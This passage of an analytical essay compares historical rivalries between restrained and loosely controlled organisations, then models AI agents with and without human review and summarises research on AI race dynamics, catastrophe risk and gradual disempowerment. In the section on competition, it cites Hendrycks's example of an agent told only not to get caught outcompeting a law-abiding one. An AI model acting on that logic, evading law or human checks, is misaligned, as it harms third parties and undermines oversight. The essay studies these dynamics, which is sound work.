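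The naval figures explain only part of the outcome. They cannot account for Dupleix's failure before 1754, because Britain and France were at peace and their fleets could not fight. Lyall himself observes that this helped Dupleix by confining the contest to land, where he was stronger. A fleet did not guarantee success either. In 1748 Admiral Boscawen besieged Pondicherry with a powerful squadron and failed to take it. The British also did not have twice as many ships everywhere. When the two squadrons met off the Coromandel coast in 1758, their first battle was hard-fought and indecisive.

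Money explains both Dupleix's failure and the later French defeat. Dupleix ran out of money in the Carnatic, and the French company was close to insolvency by 1754. After Plassey, boats carried ten million rupees from the nawab's capital down to Calcutta. Madras had spent 1.1 or 1.2 million rupees a year fighting Dupleix, so this was enough for eight years of war on that scale, although some of it went to private individuals. According to Dodwell, the Deccan could never have produced the resources that allowed the British to take Pondicherry. The British also needed ships to reach Bengal, capture Chandernagore and blockade Pondicherry, so Lyall's explanation and Dodwell's fit together quite well.

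### If Dupleix had stayed

Dupleix's position in the summer of 1754 was poor. Mysore, which was paying for the siege of Trichinopoly, was running short of money. Morari Rao, a Maratha chief who had been fighting on the French side, had accepted three lakhs of rupees to leave the country. To have any hope of winning, Dupleix would have needed the 2,000 soldiers who came with his replacement.

If France had sent Dupleix those soldiers and left him in office, he would have had a few weeks of clear superiority in August and September, and he might have taken Trichinopoly. But Watson's squadron would probably have arrived anyway, because neither reason for sending it depended on who governed Pondicherry. The British government had begun preparing it in answer to the French reinforcements, and it sailed once the French had formally refused to give up their northern districts. War would also have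 come in 1756, since its causes lay largely outside India, and Dupleix, with his treasury exhausted, would then have faced British royal troops and a hostile fleet.

The strongest reason to think Dupleix's recall mattered is what happened to the Madras army. In February 1754 Lawrence had 855 Europeans to defend Trichinopoly. In October 1756 the Madras council was able to send 800 to Bengal because the truce had ended the fighting in the Carnatic. If Dupleix had still been attacking Trichinopoly, the council would have had to choose between its ally there and Calcutta, and might have sent Clive with a much smaller force or not at all. Without Clive's army there would have been no battle of Plassey in 1757, and so no money from Bengal to pay for the siege of Pondicherry.

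The recall did hurt France in this way, but nobody in Paris could have foreseen it. The truce freed French soldiers as well as British ones, and Leyrit used his to support Bussy. To prevent the harm, Dupleix would have had to keep the British busy for years, with money he did not have, until the nawab of Bengal happened to attack Calcutta.

British restraint also contributed to the victory at Plassey. If Bombay had attacked Bussy in 1755, as the directors wanted, Clive and his men could have been deep in the Deccan when Calcutta fell. Because Bombay held back, the troops were available to take control of Bengal, a richer province than the Deccan. Dodwell calls Bombay's decision a stupid blunder that turned out luckily, because the council could not have known that Bengal was about to need an army. The outcome still counts against the view that whoever holds back must lose.

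Shovlin imagines another outcome, in which the companies turned the provisional treaty into a lasting settlement. They might then have agreed on separate areas for trade and left Indian rulers sovereign. He warns that such speculation is slippery, but the quarrel at Calcutta gives it some support. The quarrel began with defences that the British said they needed against a French fleet, so a settlement that removed the fear of that fleet might have prevented it. However, the commissioners of 1755 could not even agree on which districts each company already held, so a much larger bargain would have been fragile.

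### Did conquest pay?

Many of the people who carried it out made money from it. Mir Jafar promised 40 lakhs to the British army and navy and 12 lakhs to the Select Committee, and made large personal gifts to Clive and several others. In 1759 he also gave Clive the right to the rent that the company owed for its lands around Calcutta, so the company had to pay its own employee.

The company did worse. The money from Bengal helped it defeat the French, but governing and defending an empire threatened to use up the profits of its trade, as directors on both sides had feared. It needed the government bailout of 1773 and another rescue ten years later. In 1793 Henry Dundas, a government minister, said of the company's men, "They prospered while they were merchants, and they have never prospered since." Shovlin believes a settlement in 1754 would have served the company, Britain and the peoples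 of India better. The result for the British state is less clear, because it paid for the rescues but kept the territory.

Victory also left the British company with the problem that France had tried to solve by recalling Dupleix. Its employees in Bengal had seen how quickly they could get rich from Indian politics, and they began to treat orders from the council and the directors as open to debate. By 1764, Dodwell writes, the authorities at Calcutta were as helpless as those at Pondicherry had been in 1758. The next year Clive began a second term as governor, with instructions to bring the company's employees back under control.

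## Has the looser rival won in other cases?

Clive took control of Bengal without asking London, and London kept it. Great powers went on gaining territory this way until the 1930s. Anderson (2022), in *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, found that people on the edges of states and empires, acting without authorisation from the centre, began nearly a quarter of the important cases of great-power expansion. That sample is much broader than one quarrel in southern India, but it does not compare a restrained side with a looser one. Rivalries between companies, two old and two recent, provide better evidence for that comparison.

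### Conquests that nobody ordered

Anderson's book *Inadvertent Expansion* sorts 258 acquisitions by great powers between 1816 and 2014 into those the capital intended and those its agents carried out on their own. The unauthorised ones took place between 1818 and 1932. Seven of the nine great powers had at least one, all except Austria-Hungary and China.

Sind, now part of Pakistan, is one of the best-known cases. In January 1843 Major General Charles Napier of the British East India Company marched on Hyderabad with 3,000 men, having decided for himself that the local rulers were tyrannical and a threat. At Miani he beat an army nearly four times as large, and 63 of his own men were killed. He then exiled the rulers and declared Sind British. The company's directors passed a resolution condemning him and calling for the territory's return. Robert Peel, the prime minister, privately called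 the affair "unconscionable folly". But the cabinet kept Sind, with its nearly two million people. Gladstone, a member of the cabinet, later recalled that keeping it had seemed less harmful than abandoning it.

In Anderson's explanation of such cases, an agent first takes territory because his government cannot watch him closely, usually because messages travel slowly but sometimes because civilians have little control over the army. The government must then decide whether to keep the territory. By then, what was spent on the conquest cannot be recovered, people at home want the government to stand by its own men, and withdrawal would look like a humiliation. These pressures can lead a government to keep land that it would never have agreed to conquer. Governments refuse mainly when keeping the land would put them in danger from other powers, such as economic isolation, a serious crisis or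 a major war. No other military power had much interest in Sind, so London risked little by keeping it.

The French refusal of 1754 predates Anderson's data by sixty years, but it fits the theory fairly well. Paris had little control over Dupleix and risked a wider war with Britain if it backed him. It was also under less pressure to accept what he had done than London was over Sind. Napier had finished before London heard of it, whereas most of the cost of making Dupleix ruler of the south still lay ahead. London did not risk a wider war by keeping Bengal, since Britain and France were already at war.

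The data show that governments often gained land through agents they could not control. They give less support to the idea that restraint loses. They cover only territory that great powers acquired, leaving out adventures that failed or that the capital disowned, so they cannot show how often unauthorised grabs succeeded. Roughly three-quarters of the acquisitions were also intended by the capital, so a state that kept tight control of its officers could still build an empire by ordering them to take territory.

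### Dutch control and British tolerance

The Dutch and British East India Companies competed in Asia for nearly two centuries and, for much of that time, treated their agents quite differently. In *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (2006), Erikson and Bearman used records of 4,572 British voyages between 1601 and 1833 to argue that the British company owed much of its success to captains who disobeyed it.

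Both companies began by trading within Asia as well as between Asia and Europe. They might buy cotton in western India, sell it in Java, and use the profit to buy pepper for home. The Dutch were better at this. The British company had less capital and kept falling behind, so it gradually withdrew from trade within Asia and formally gave it up by 1680. It also stopped spending much on watching its employees. To keep them content, it allowed ships' officers much cargo space for their own goods on voyages between Asian ports.

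A captain could make money with that space only by staying in Asia. The company expected a ship to spend about six months there, load and go home. Captains who wanted to trade for themselves dawdled from port to port until they missed the season for rounding the Cape of Good Hope, which gave them another year in Asia. The company leased its ships and had to pay the owners for lateness, charges that may have reached 36% of the profits in some sailing seasons.

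The Dutch company was unwilling to give up profit in this way and tried to control its agents by running its Asian trade through a single headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta. Erikson and Bearman, drawing on the sociologist Julia Adams, write that the officials at Batavia concentrated on existing income and neglected new markets. They failed to pursue direct trade with China, for instance. Officials there also spent and stole a good deal of the money. By the middle of the eighteenth century, the British company was the largest commercial interest in the region.

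Captains did not record their private trading in the company's books, so Erikson and Bearman inferred it from the ships' movements. They counted a voyage as private if the ship stayed in Asia longer than the average for its season and returned to a port it had already visited, excluding simple trips back and forth between two ports. Of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764, 288 met the test. As a check, they looked at the captains' experience, since trading privately required knowledge of local customs and officials. Among captains who already knew four or more of the regions on their route, 27 of 41 voyages looked private, compared with 66 of 367 among those who knew only one.

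They then mapped all the ports that British ships connected in each four-year period and removed the private voyages. Without those voyages, the British network of the 1710s and 1720s split in two, roughly between India and the lands further east. It held together much better when they instead removed the same number of other voyages to the same destinations. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to find new ports that later became part of the company's trade. A company with many routes between its markets heard more about prices and could find goods elsewhere when one port ran short.

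Part of this result comes from the definition. A ship that stays longer and sails in circles will visit more ports than one that loads and leaves, so taking such ships off the map would remove more connections in any case. The finding about new ports is less open to this objection, though longer voyages would help there too. The evidence is also lopsided, since the voyage records are all British and the account of Dutch decline comes from other scholars' work. And a well-connected network isn't necessarily profitable. Still, the mechanism is believable. Captains on the spot could see opportunities that nobody in London or Batavia knew about, and only the British captains had much reason to pursue them.

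The directors in London did not plan any of this. They wrote constantly to demand speed, made captains swear oaths and post bonds, and paid bonuses to those who returned on time. They got real control only late in the eighteenth century, after they had gained far more resources from Bengal and reformed the sale of captaincies. By then they were already ahead of the Dutch, and they did not lose that lead by tightening control.

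The private traders and the company needed each other equally. The traders used its ships, warehouses and protection, and Erikson and Bearman doubt that free merchants could have done the same without them. So the Dutch lost to a rival that kept a central organisation but was lax about one kind of misconduct. This also took a long time, as the British company remained weaker than the Dutch one throughout the seventeenth century. The companies were not always enemies either. *Competitive Collaboration* (Ruoss 2017) argues that from the 1650s they built shared networks for trade, capital and information.

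Loosely controlled captains also harmed people outside the company. In 1753 Henry Kent, captain of the *Dragon*, stopped for months in Madagascar on his way to India. He traded guns, ammunition and alcohol for provisions and slaves, built slave quarters on board, took on 74 people and then 71 more from another ship, and put down a small revolt. The company was not officially in the slave trade at the time. Its records show that it suffered an extra year's delay, but not what became of the captives.

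### Two fur companies

The Hudson's Bay Company, chartered in 1670, employed salaried managers and waited at posts on the shore of Hudson Bay for Indigenous traders to bring furs. Carlos and Lewis, in their economic history of the trade, contrast this with the French system of selling licences and leasing posts, which gave central authorities little influence but sent traders deep into the interior. After Britain took Canada in 1763, Scottish and English merchants in Montreal took over the French routes, and the most important group became the North West Company.

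The North West Company gave its agents a stake in the business. Its shareholders included merchants in Montreal and "wintering partners", who lived and traded in the interior. They all met once a year to decide how to run the company. *Fort Vancouver*, a history of a trading post on the Pacific side, credits this system, and the chance for able young clerks to become partners, with making the company aggressive and efficient.

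The older company's traders had neither the incentive nor the information to respond. Scott Stephen explains in an account of the company's crisis that London fixed the rates at which they exchanged goods for furs. They did not know what the company paid for those goods and could not calculate a profit or loss from its accounts. London also told them to avoid conflict. When the Montreal traders occupied an island in the company's bay in 1803, the crew sent to remove them refused to attack. By then the Montreal traders had three-quarters of the fur trade.

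This is a less plain case of restraint losing than it looks, because the Hudson's Bay Company had lived with its small share for years. *The Causes and Origins of the North American Fur Trade Rivalry* (Carlos, 1981) describes the early competition as passive rather than predatory. Napoleon brought the company close to ruin by closing most of Europe to British trade in 1806 and 1807. By 1808 the company had three years' stock of furs and had sold none for export in two years. At the beginning of 1809 it had just over £101 in the bank, and it could not pay a dividend that year. Shares that had cost £250 were selling for less than £60.

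The directors considered three plans. George Wollaston, a director, wanted the company to stop trading on its own account and sell goods to its traders, who would do business for themselves. Others objected that independent traders would soon break away and that one successful lawsuit could destroy the company's chartered rights. Colin Robertson, who had worked for the North West Company, wanted to hire Canadians and attack the rival at once in the Athabasca country, its richest source of beaver. In 1810 the directors chose the plan of Andrew Wedderburn, a sugar merchant later called Colvile. It gave senior traders a share of the profits and more freedom to set local prices, but it kept the trade as a whole under London's control, cut expenses and replaced the accounting system. It postponed the attack on Athabasca until the company had put its own territory in order.

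In 1812 the company made its first profit in years, and by 1815 it was paying dividends again. Some experienced traders thought the plan ignorant, and Stephen agrees that parts of it were naive. The recovery can't be credited to the reform alone, because costs fell at the same time and the European market reopened as Napoleon lost. But the company had found a middle course between keeping its old restraint and abandoning control. It loosened its control over prices, where local knowledge mattered, while learning much more about what its traders were doing.

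In other respects the directors in London became more assertive. *The Making of a Company Colony* (Bradford and Connors, 2020) describes how, between 1810 and 1816, they went from claiming only trading rights to claiming legal and political authority over their territory, and tried to persuade the British government that no one else could legitimately govern it. A less disciplined rival could not easily make the same claim.

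The two companies then fought, hiring bullies and kidnapping each other's men. Lord Selkirk, a large shareholder in the Hudson's Bay Company, seized Fort William, the North West Company's main inland base, and that company lost two years' trade. Neither side could win outright, and they had been negotiating on and off since 1804, when the North West Company offered £103,000 for the right to use the short, cheap route through Hudson Bay. Carlos and Hoffman (1986), in *The North American Fur Trade*, used the companies' letters to each other to study why they took so long to agree. Neither company knew what the other would accept, and each had committed itself to a strategy that made the talks break down. The merger of 1821 finally let them earn the highest joint profit, but by then they had killed so many animals that much of the possible gain was gone.

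Beaver had suffered from competition before. French posts appeared near York Factory, one of the Hudson's Bay Company's main stations, around 1740. The company's yearly intake there rose to about 34,300 pelts, then fell to an average of 15,500 in the 1760s. Rising prices in Europe also explain some of the overhunting. But a trader who bought fewer pelts could not save the beaver for later if his competitor would buy them now.

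It is hard to say which company won when the two merged in 1821. The merged firm kept the Hudson's Bay Company's name, charter and route, and Parliament gave it exclusive trade. It had no serious competitor until the late 1840s. But the Canadian Encyclopedia's *History of the North West Company* records that 32 of the 53 field officers who became shareholders came from the North West Company, and only 21 from the Hudson's Bay Company. Men in the field received forty of the hundred shares in the profits. The tighter company survived, but with many of the looser company's people and much of its way of paying them.

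### Skipping the checks in share trading

In US share trading, customers left for looser brokers to avoid a check that took a fraction of a millisecond. A trading firm that does not belong to an exchange has to send its orders through a broker that does. Normally the broker's computer first checks whether the customer can pay for each order and whether the size or price looks like a mistake. High-speed trading firms make their money by reaching the exchange before others, so they did not want to wait. Some brokers therefore let these firms use the broker's exchange identifier to send orders straight to the market unchecked, a practice known as "naked access".

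The research firm Aite Group estimated in 2009 that naked access accounted for 38% of US share trading by volume. Even half that share would mean that the practice had spread widely. All the conditions under which restraint loses were present. The broker's check on orders slowed every trade, only one trader could take a given price, and customers who disliked the delay could change brokers. The broker remained responsible for trades under its identifier, but if a faulty program ran up debts larger than the broker could pay, the losses would spread to other firms.

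The brokers that kept their checks lost the customers who cared most about speed. They survived because a few microseconds make no difference to customers such as a pension fund buying shares to hold for a decade.

In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, adopted a market access rule that ended the practice. Any broker with direct access to an exchange had to run automatic checks before each order went out and block orders that exceeded preset credit limits or appeared to be errors. The broker also had to keep those checks under its own control. Since the rule bound every broker, customers could no longer escape the delay from the checks by switching brokers. High-speed trading continued, and brokers competed to make the checks faster.

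The rule did not save Knight Capital, a trading firm that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against Knight, a technician installed new software on seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers in the summer of 2012 but missed the last one, which still contained a long-disused function. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders set that function off. It sent out new orders continuously because it could no longer detect when an order was complete. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million.

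Knight had a chance to catch the fault before trading began. An internal system sent 97 emails about an error, but they were not designed as alerts and staff did not act on them. Once the trouble started, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made things worse. Knight had a limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The SEC fined the firm $12 million for breaking the market access rule.

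Outside investors rescued Knight within days, and a rival, Getco, took it over the following year. The case shows how quickly an error can wipe out what a firm has earned by being fast, when the firm has to pay for the error itself. It also shows that even people watching on site may not be able to help when a system trades thousands of times a second. It does not show that restraint wins, because Knight's competitors had not necessarily been more careful.

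### Driverless taxis

Cruise and Waymo both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, and Cruise moved faster there. General Motors owned most of Cruise. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and belonged to Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, but Cruise was the first to get permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, in June 2022. Waymo got the same permission in August 2023, when the state allowed both companies to charge for rides across the city at all hours. By then, Cruise was preparing to open in several other cities.

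Within days of that decision, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and California's motor vehicle department asked the company to halve its fleet in the city. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and Cruise had not properly disclosed the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide that week, and its chief executive resigned in November. A year later the company admitted submitting a false report to a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 fine. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion.

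Waymo kept its permits and went on adding cities. It was giving about 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and more than 400,000 in February 2026, when it announced $16 billion of new funding. Tesla had a reputation for moving quickly, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had been promising driverless taxis for years. But when it started a small service in Austin in June 2025, it used more human supervision than Waymo did, with an employee in the passenger seat to watch the car. It began offering some rides without that employee in January 2026.

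Waymo's caution may not be the main reason it did better than Cruise. Waymo started earlier, had a very rich owner, and may have had better technology. Cruise was also unlucky, since a human driver caused the first collision, but it was responsible for what it did afterwards. A driverless taxi company can operate only where regulators allow it, so it needs their trust, and mishandling a single serious accident can shut it down everywhere. Once Cruise lost its permit, its head start in San Francisco was of little use.

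### What separates the cases

The restrained side lost ground when its agents could have found something valuable that their principal did not know about or could not reach in time. Dutch officials did not open the China trade, traders on Hudson Bay did not go to Athabasca, and brokers that checked orders could not sell speed. In each case, a competitor could take the opportunity, and customers or suppliers were free to deal with whoever came first.

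Mistakes did less harm to the organisation in the older cases. A British captain who wasted a season cost his company money but could not endanger its charter, and the people who suffered most from voyages like Kent's could not make the company pay. Napier's victims had no recourse either. Knight and Cruise suffered heavily from their own errors, Knight through trading losses and Cruise through the loss of a permit. An organisation gains most from loose agents when it keeps what they win and others bear the damage, so such a gain is not evidence that looseness is good for anyone else.

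Restrained companies also had longer to adjust than we would expect from the argument. The Dutch company led for most of a century. The Hudson's Bay Company survived with a quarter of the trade or less because it had a better route, an old charter and directors willing to lend it money. It changed its methods only when a war destroyed its market. Waymo could keep operating after coming second in San Francisco because Alphabet kept funding it. A small firm without such protection might have failed before its faster competitor made a serious mistake.

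These are only a few well-known cases, and people remember rivalries in which somebody lost badly. There may have been many others in which the looser and tighter firms both did reasonably well.

None of the successful restraints required a person to approve each action. The Hudson's Bay Company gave its traders a share of the profits and better accounts. The SEC made brokers use automatic checks, and Waymo tested its cars at length before letting them drive. Batavia's insistence on running everything through one office comes closest to making agents wait for human review, and it hurt the Dutch company. These cases therefore support restraint in general more than they support requiring a person to approve every step an AI agent takes.

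## When does the restrained side lose, in theory?

Whether restraint costs a firm money depends on how much more work an unchecked agent would do and how much of the damage the firm would have to pay for. The historical cases don't show where the thresholds lie, but an invented example makes them easier to work out.

### Two firms with the same AI agent

Suppose two firms run identical AI agents. The fast firm lets its agent work without checks, and the agent completes 100 tasks a day. The careful firm has a person check every task before it takes effect, which limits its agent to the speed of human review, 20 tasks a day. Each task is worth 10 units of money to either firm, and each check costs 2. Both agents get 1% of tasks wrong. Checkers catch 80% of these errors, so 0.2% of the careful firm's tasks still go wrong.

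Each error that gets through does harm worth L. The firm pays for a share s of that harm, where 0 means that other people bear all of it and 1 means that the firm does. The average task therefore costs the fast firm 0.01sL in damage and the careful firm 0.002sL. Their daily profits are:

- Fast firm: 100 × (10 − 0.01sL)
- Careful firm: 20 × (8 − 0.002sL)

The fast firm and the careful firm earn the same when sL, the cost of one error to the firm itself, is 875. The fast firm earns more when sL is lower, and the careful firm earns more when it is higher. The last two columns of the table also subtract the harm to other people.

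| Harm per error (L) | Share the firm pays (s) | Fast firm's profit | Careful firm's profit | Fast firm's net value to everyone | Careful firm's net value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 140 | 500 | 140 |
| 2,000 | 1 | −1,000 | 80 | −1,000 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 600 | 144 | −1,000 | 80 |

In the first case, the fast firm does better and nobody has reason to object, since it pays for all its damage and still produces more. In the second, errors are four times as harmful, so the firm loses 1,000 a day and has to start checking or stop. In the third, errors are as harmful as in the second, but the firm pays for only a fifth of the damage. Its agent produces 1,000 of value a day and 2,000 of harm, of which 1,600 falls on other people. The fast firm still beats the careful one, by a wider margin than in the first case. It would have to pay for about 44% of the harm before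 checking became more profitable.

How much of the harm from an agent's error falls on the firm using it depends on the kind of error. If the agent corrupts the firm's own accounts, the firm bears nearly all the harm, but if it leaks a little information about millions of strangers, the firm may bear almost none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

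The careful firm's disadvantage comes mostly from the limit on how much its checkers can do, and much less from their cost. A check costs 2 and prevents 0.008sL of damage on average, so it pays for itself whenever sL is above 250. If the careful firm had enough people to check all 100 tasks, it would earn 700 a day in the first case, compared with the fast firm's 500. A firm could also raise the limit by having people check only the riskiest tasks.

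A faster agent hardly changes which firm is ahead. If the unchecked agent did 1,000 tasks a day and the checkers still managed 20, the break-even value of sL would rise only from 875 to about 988. It could never exceed 1,000, because above that an unchecked task loses money on average. But the gap in profit would grow much wider. In the first case, the fast firm would earn 5,000 a day, while the careful firm would still earn 140.

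Better reliability matters more. If the agent made a tenth as many errors, the break-even value would be ten times as high, at 8,750. A check that made sense for an unreliable agent can therefore become a waste of money as the agent improves, unless the remaining errors are much more harmful.

### What the example leaves out

The example treats every task as equally valuable, but a real firm would send its most valuable work to the checkers first and lose less from the limit. It also assumes that checkers stay alert. If review becomes habitual, they may catch far fewer than 80% of errors.

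Averages also hide the effect of rare disasters. Suppose that the agent goes wrong once in 100,000 tasks, and that each error does 2,000,000 of harm. The average harm from unchecked work is still 2,000 a day, but the fast firm now runs for about 1,000 days between errors, earning 1,000,000 at 1,000 a day. Even if it had saved all of this, it could pay for only half the damage before going bankrupt. A law that made it liable for all the damage could not raise the share it actually paid much above half, unless the law also required insurance. Until the error happened, the careful firm would seem to be wasting its money for nearly three years.

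Each of the two firms would also earn the same if the other closed, so the example can't show an unrestrained rival taking what a restrained firm gives up.

### Racing for one prize

Economists and AI researchers have built several models in which developers race to reach some advanced form of AI. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents one of the simplest. Developers have to complete a fixed number of steps. A developer that follows safety procedures pays an extra cost and moves more slowly. Skipping the procedures risks a disaster that hurts only the developer that skipped them. It may still accept that risk because coming second is worth so much less than coming first.

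In most of the other models, a disaster hurts everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early example. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value they place on a rival's success depends on their enmity, e, which runs from 0, when they don't care who wins, to 1, when losing is as bad as a disaster.

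Suppose that no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The two effects balance when safety equals μ/(en), where n is the number of teams and μ is the range over which their skill varies. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, each chooses 1/5, and the chance rises to 80%.

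But if μ is at least e times n, every team chooses complete safety, because differences in skill are then so large that cutting corners seldom changes who wins. In this model, competition undermines restraint only when carelessness gives a real advantage and the teams mind losing.

Knowing more about rivals makes disaster more likely. When all the teams know each other's skill, the most skilled one always wins, but it has to cut back on safety if the runner-up is close behind. With two teams and the same values as before, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds.

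Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls "doom" but delays the firm's AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

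They also find that once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

In an invented example, AGI carries a 20% risk of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and the winner gains 10 if there is no catastrophe. Winning is then worth an expected 8 − 20, or −12. But if a rival is going ahead, a firm that stays out expects −20. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, without adding to the risk, it expects 4 − 20, or −16. Each firm therefore does better by racing if the other races, even though both would get 0 if neither did.

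Here a firm races even if it fully expects to suffer in a catastrophe, because it can't avoid the loss by being careful on its own. In the worked example, by contrast, a firm had good reason to slow down if it bore all the damage from its own errors.

### Do more rivals make it worse?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think so, but one of them, Polborn, had reached the opposite result a year earlier. In his *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. For AI, he takes this to mean how much the system may do independently, which is closer to the question of human review than a choice between research budgets is.

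In his model, the risk of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted system. A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival therefore reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it relaxes its limits to match that rival's. All the developers end up with the same limits, and the developer that most wants to win determines how loose those are. If a small technical edge nearly guarantees victory, they drop their restrictions altogether, even when they all fear a catastrophe far more than they value winning.

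Polborn finds that two rivals are the worst case if the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. With many competitors, loosening the limits slightly is less likely to decide who wins, so each has less reason to do it.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, supports the later paper. In Gan's model, labs choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. In the basic version, each lab chooses 11% when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. As the number of labs grows, each accounts for a smaller fraction of the total danger and so has less reason to slow down. In another version, every lab carries a fixed amount of danger, so each newcomer adds to the total. Labs may then slow down as others join, but the overall risk still rose in every case Gan calculated,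 up to five labs.

The effect of adding rivals depends on how one developer's caution affects the total risk. If the least restrained system alone determines the total risk, as in Polborn's model, caution by other developers does not reduce it. If every system adds some risk, a careful developer reduces the total but gets only part of the benefit.

### How rivals respond to one firm's restraint

The argument that restraint loses assumes that a rival will press ahead when one firm holds back. According to UChicago Harris, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that competitors should slow down too if the firm can convince them that it will spend more on safety and move more cautiously. All the firms may then be better off. But a firm that could secretly speed up again may find it hard to convince its competitors.

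Gan gives a numerical example of one lab restraining itself alone. Three labs are in what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs put half their computing power into research, they finish this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses them as illustrations rather than estimates.

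If one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, compared with 6% if all three labs made the same cut. Under Gan's formula for the contest, the lone lab's chance of leading the market and winning the commercial prize would also drop from one in three to about 1%.

Milder restraint reduces a lab's chances much less. Suppose the lab cuts research to 10% of its computing power and its rivals settle at 46%. It then finishes only about ten months after them, because its computing power keeps growing in the meantime. By the same formula, it still has roughly a 19% chance of the prize. That figure depends on how much the market rewards an early arrival. Gan sets the reward at the level that makes the labs race at the assumed speed, which means a one-year lead over two level rivals raises a lab's chance from 33%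 to 55%. If the first to arrive took everything, even a short delay would be ruinous.

In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow only if the prize is large compared with what a lab would be worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With two labs the rival always slows, but with four the prize has to be worth more than eight times what each lab has without it. One firm's caution is therefore least likely to spread in a crowded market with a modest prize.

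The labs in Gan's model choose a fixed pace, but real competitors can watch each other and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome, meaning the only one in which neither firm would gain by changing course alone. When the danger is intermediate, racing is stable, but so is both firms holding back to a safe pace. When the danger is high, only holding back is stable. A firm that gets ahead while both are holding back eventually pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. High danger therefore helps protect the restrained side, because the rival also wants to survive.

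This protection works poorly when firms can hide what they are doing. If a firm can keep its progress secret until it releases a product, it can build a longer lead before its rival reacts, so breaking away is more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find something similar when a firm that stops can never restart. At high levels of risk, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see at once that the other has stopped, they stop before the danger goes too far. If the news travels slowly, each prefers to wait for the other to stop first, and they may race until disaster strikes. They are certain to race until disaster if each has too little trust that the other is willing to stop at all. The directors of the East India companies, who waited half a year for news from Madras, would have had trouble both seeing promptly that a rival had stopped and trusting that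 it was willing to.

These race models describe a handful of developers, a prize that goes mainly to one of them, and a disaster that ruins them all. The worked example better describes the choice facing an insurer that uses AI agents to process claims, because several insurers can prosper at once and one firm's mistakes will rarely destroy the others. The companies that build the most advanced AI are closer to the race models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that those which delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious competitors.

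### Does competition weed out careful firms?

Hendrycks, whose scenario of companies gradually dropping their checks appeared earlier, makes a version of the argument that does not depend on a single prize. He compares AI development to natural selection, which operates when things vary, some variants do better than others, and the successful ones get copied. AI agents will vary because companies give them different goals and limits. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told only not to get caught, so Hendrycks expects the second to do better in general. Companies with weaker designs will then copy the stronger ones, and looser limits will spread even if nobody wanted that.

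*Gradual Disempowerment* applies similar reasoning to whole firms. Companies can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train, so investors will prefer firms that rely on AI. Governments also tax and regulate human work much more heavily than AI's. Once people expect AI to take over a job, they stop training for it. This could make human review harder to keep up, because fewer people would be able to judge the AI's work, and the careful firm's checkers in the worked example would become scarcer or more expensive.

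Market competition alone may not eliminate AI systems that shift production towards the needs of machines. In a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes, which Polborn summarises, such systems have an evolutionary advantage, and competition can't eliminate them unless they are perfectly transparent.

Selection of this kind favours whatever is profitable, and loose limits on agents are not always profitable. In the second case of the worked example, the fast firm loses 1,000 a day and the careful one survives. One of Hendrycks's examples of a weak limit is an instruction to risk getting caught if the fines do not exceed the profits. If fines were large enough and reliably enforced, the agent that obeys the law would have the advantage.

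Even where looseness is more profitable, a careful firm can survive. The one in the first case makes 140 a day, and it could go on doing so indefinitely next to a rival making 500. Selection would remove it only if something turned its lower profit into failure.

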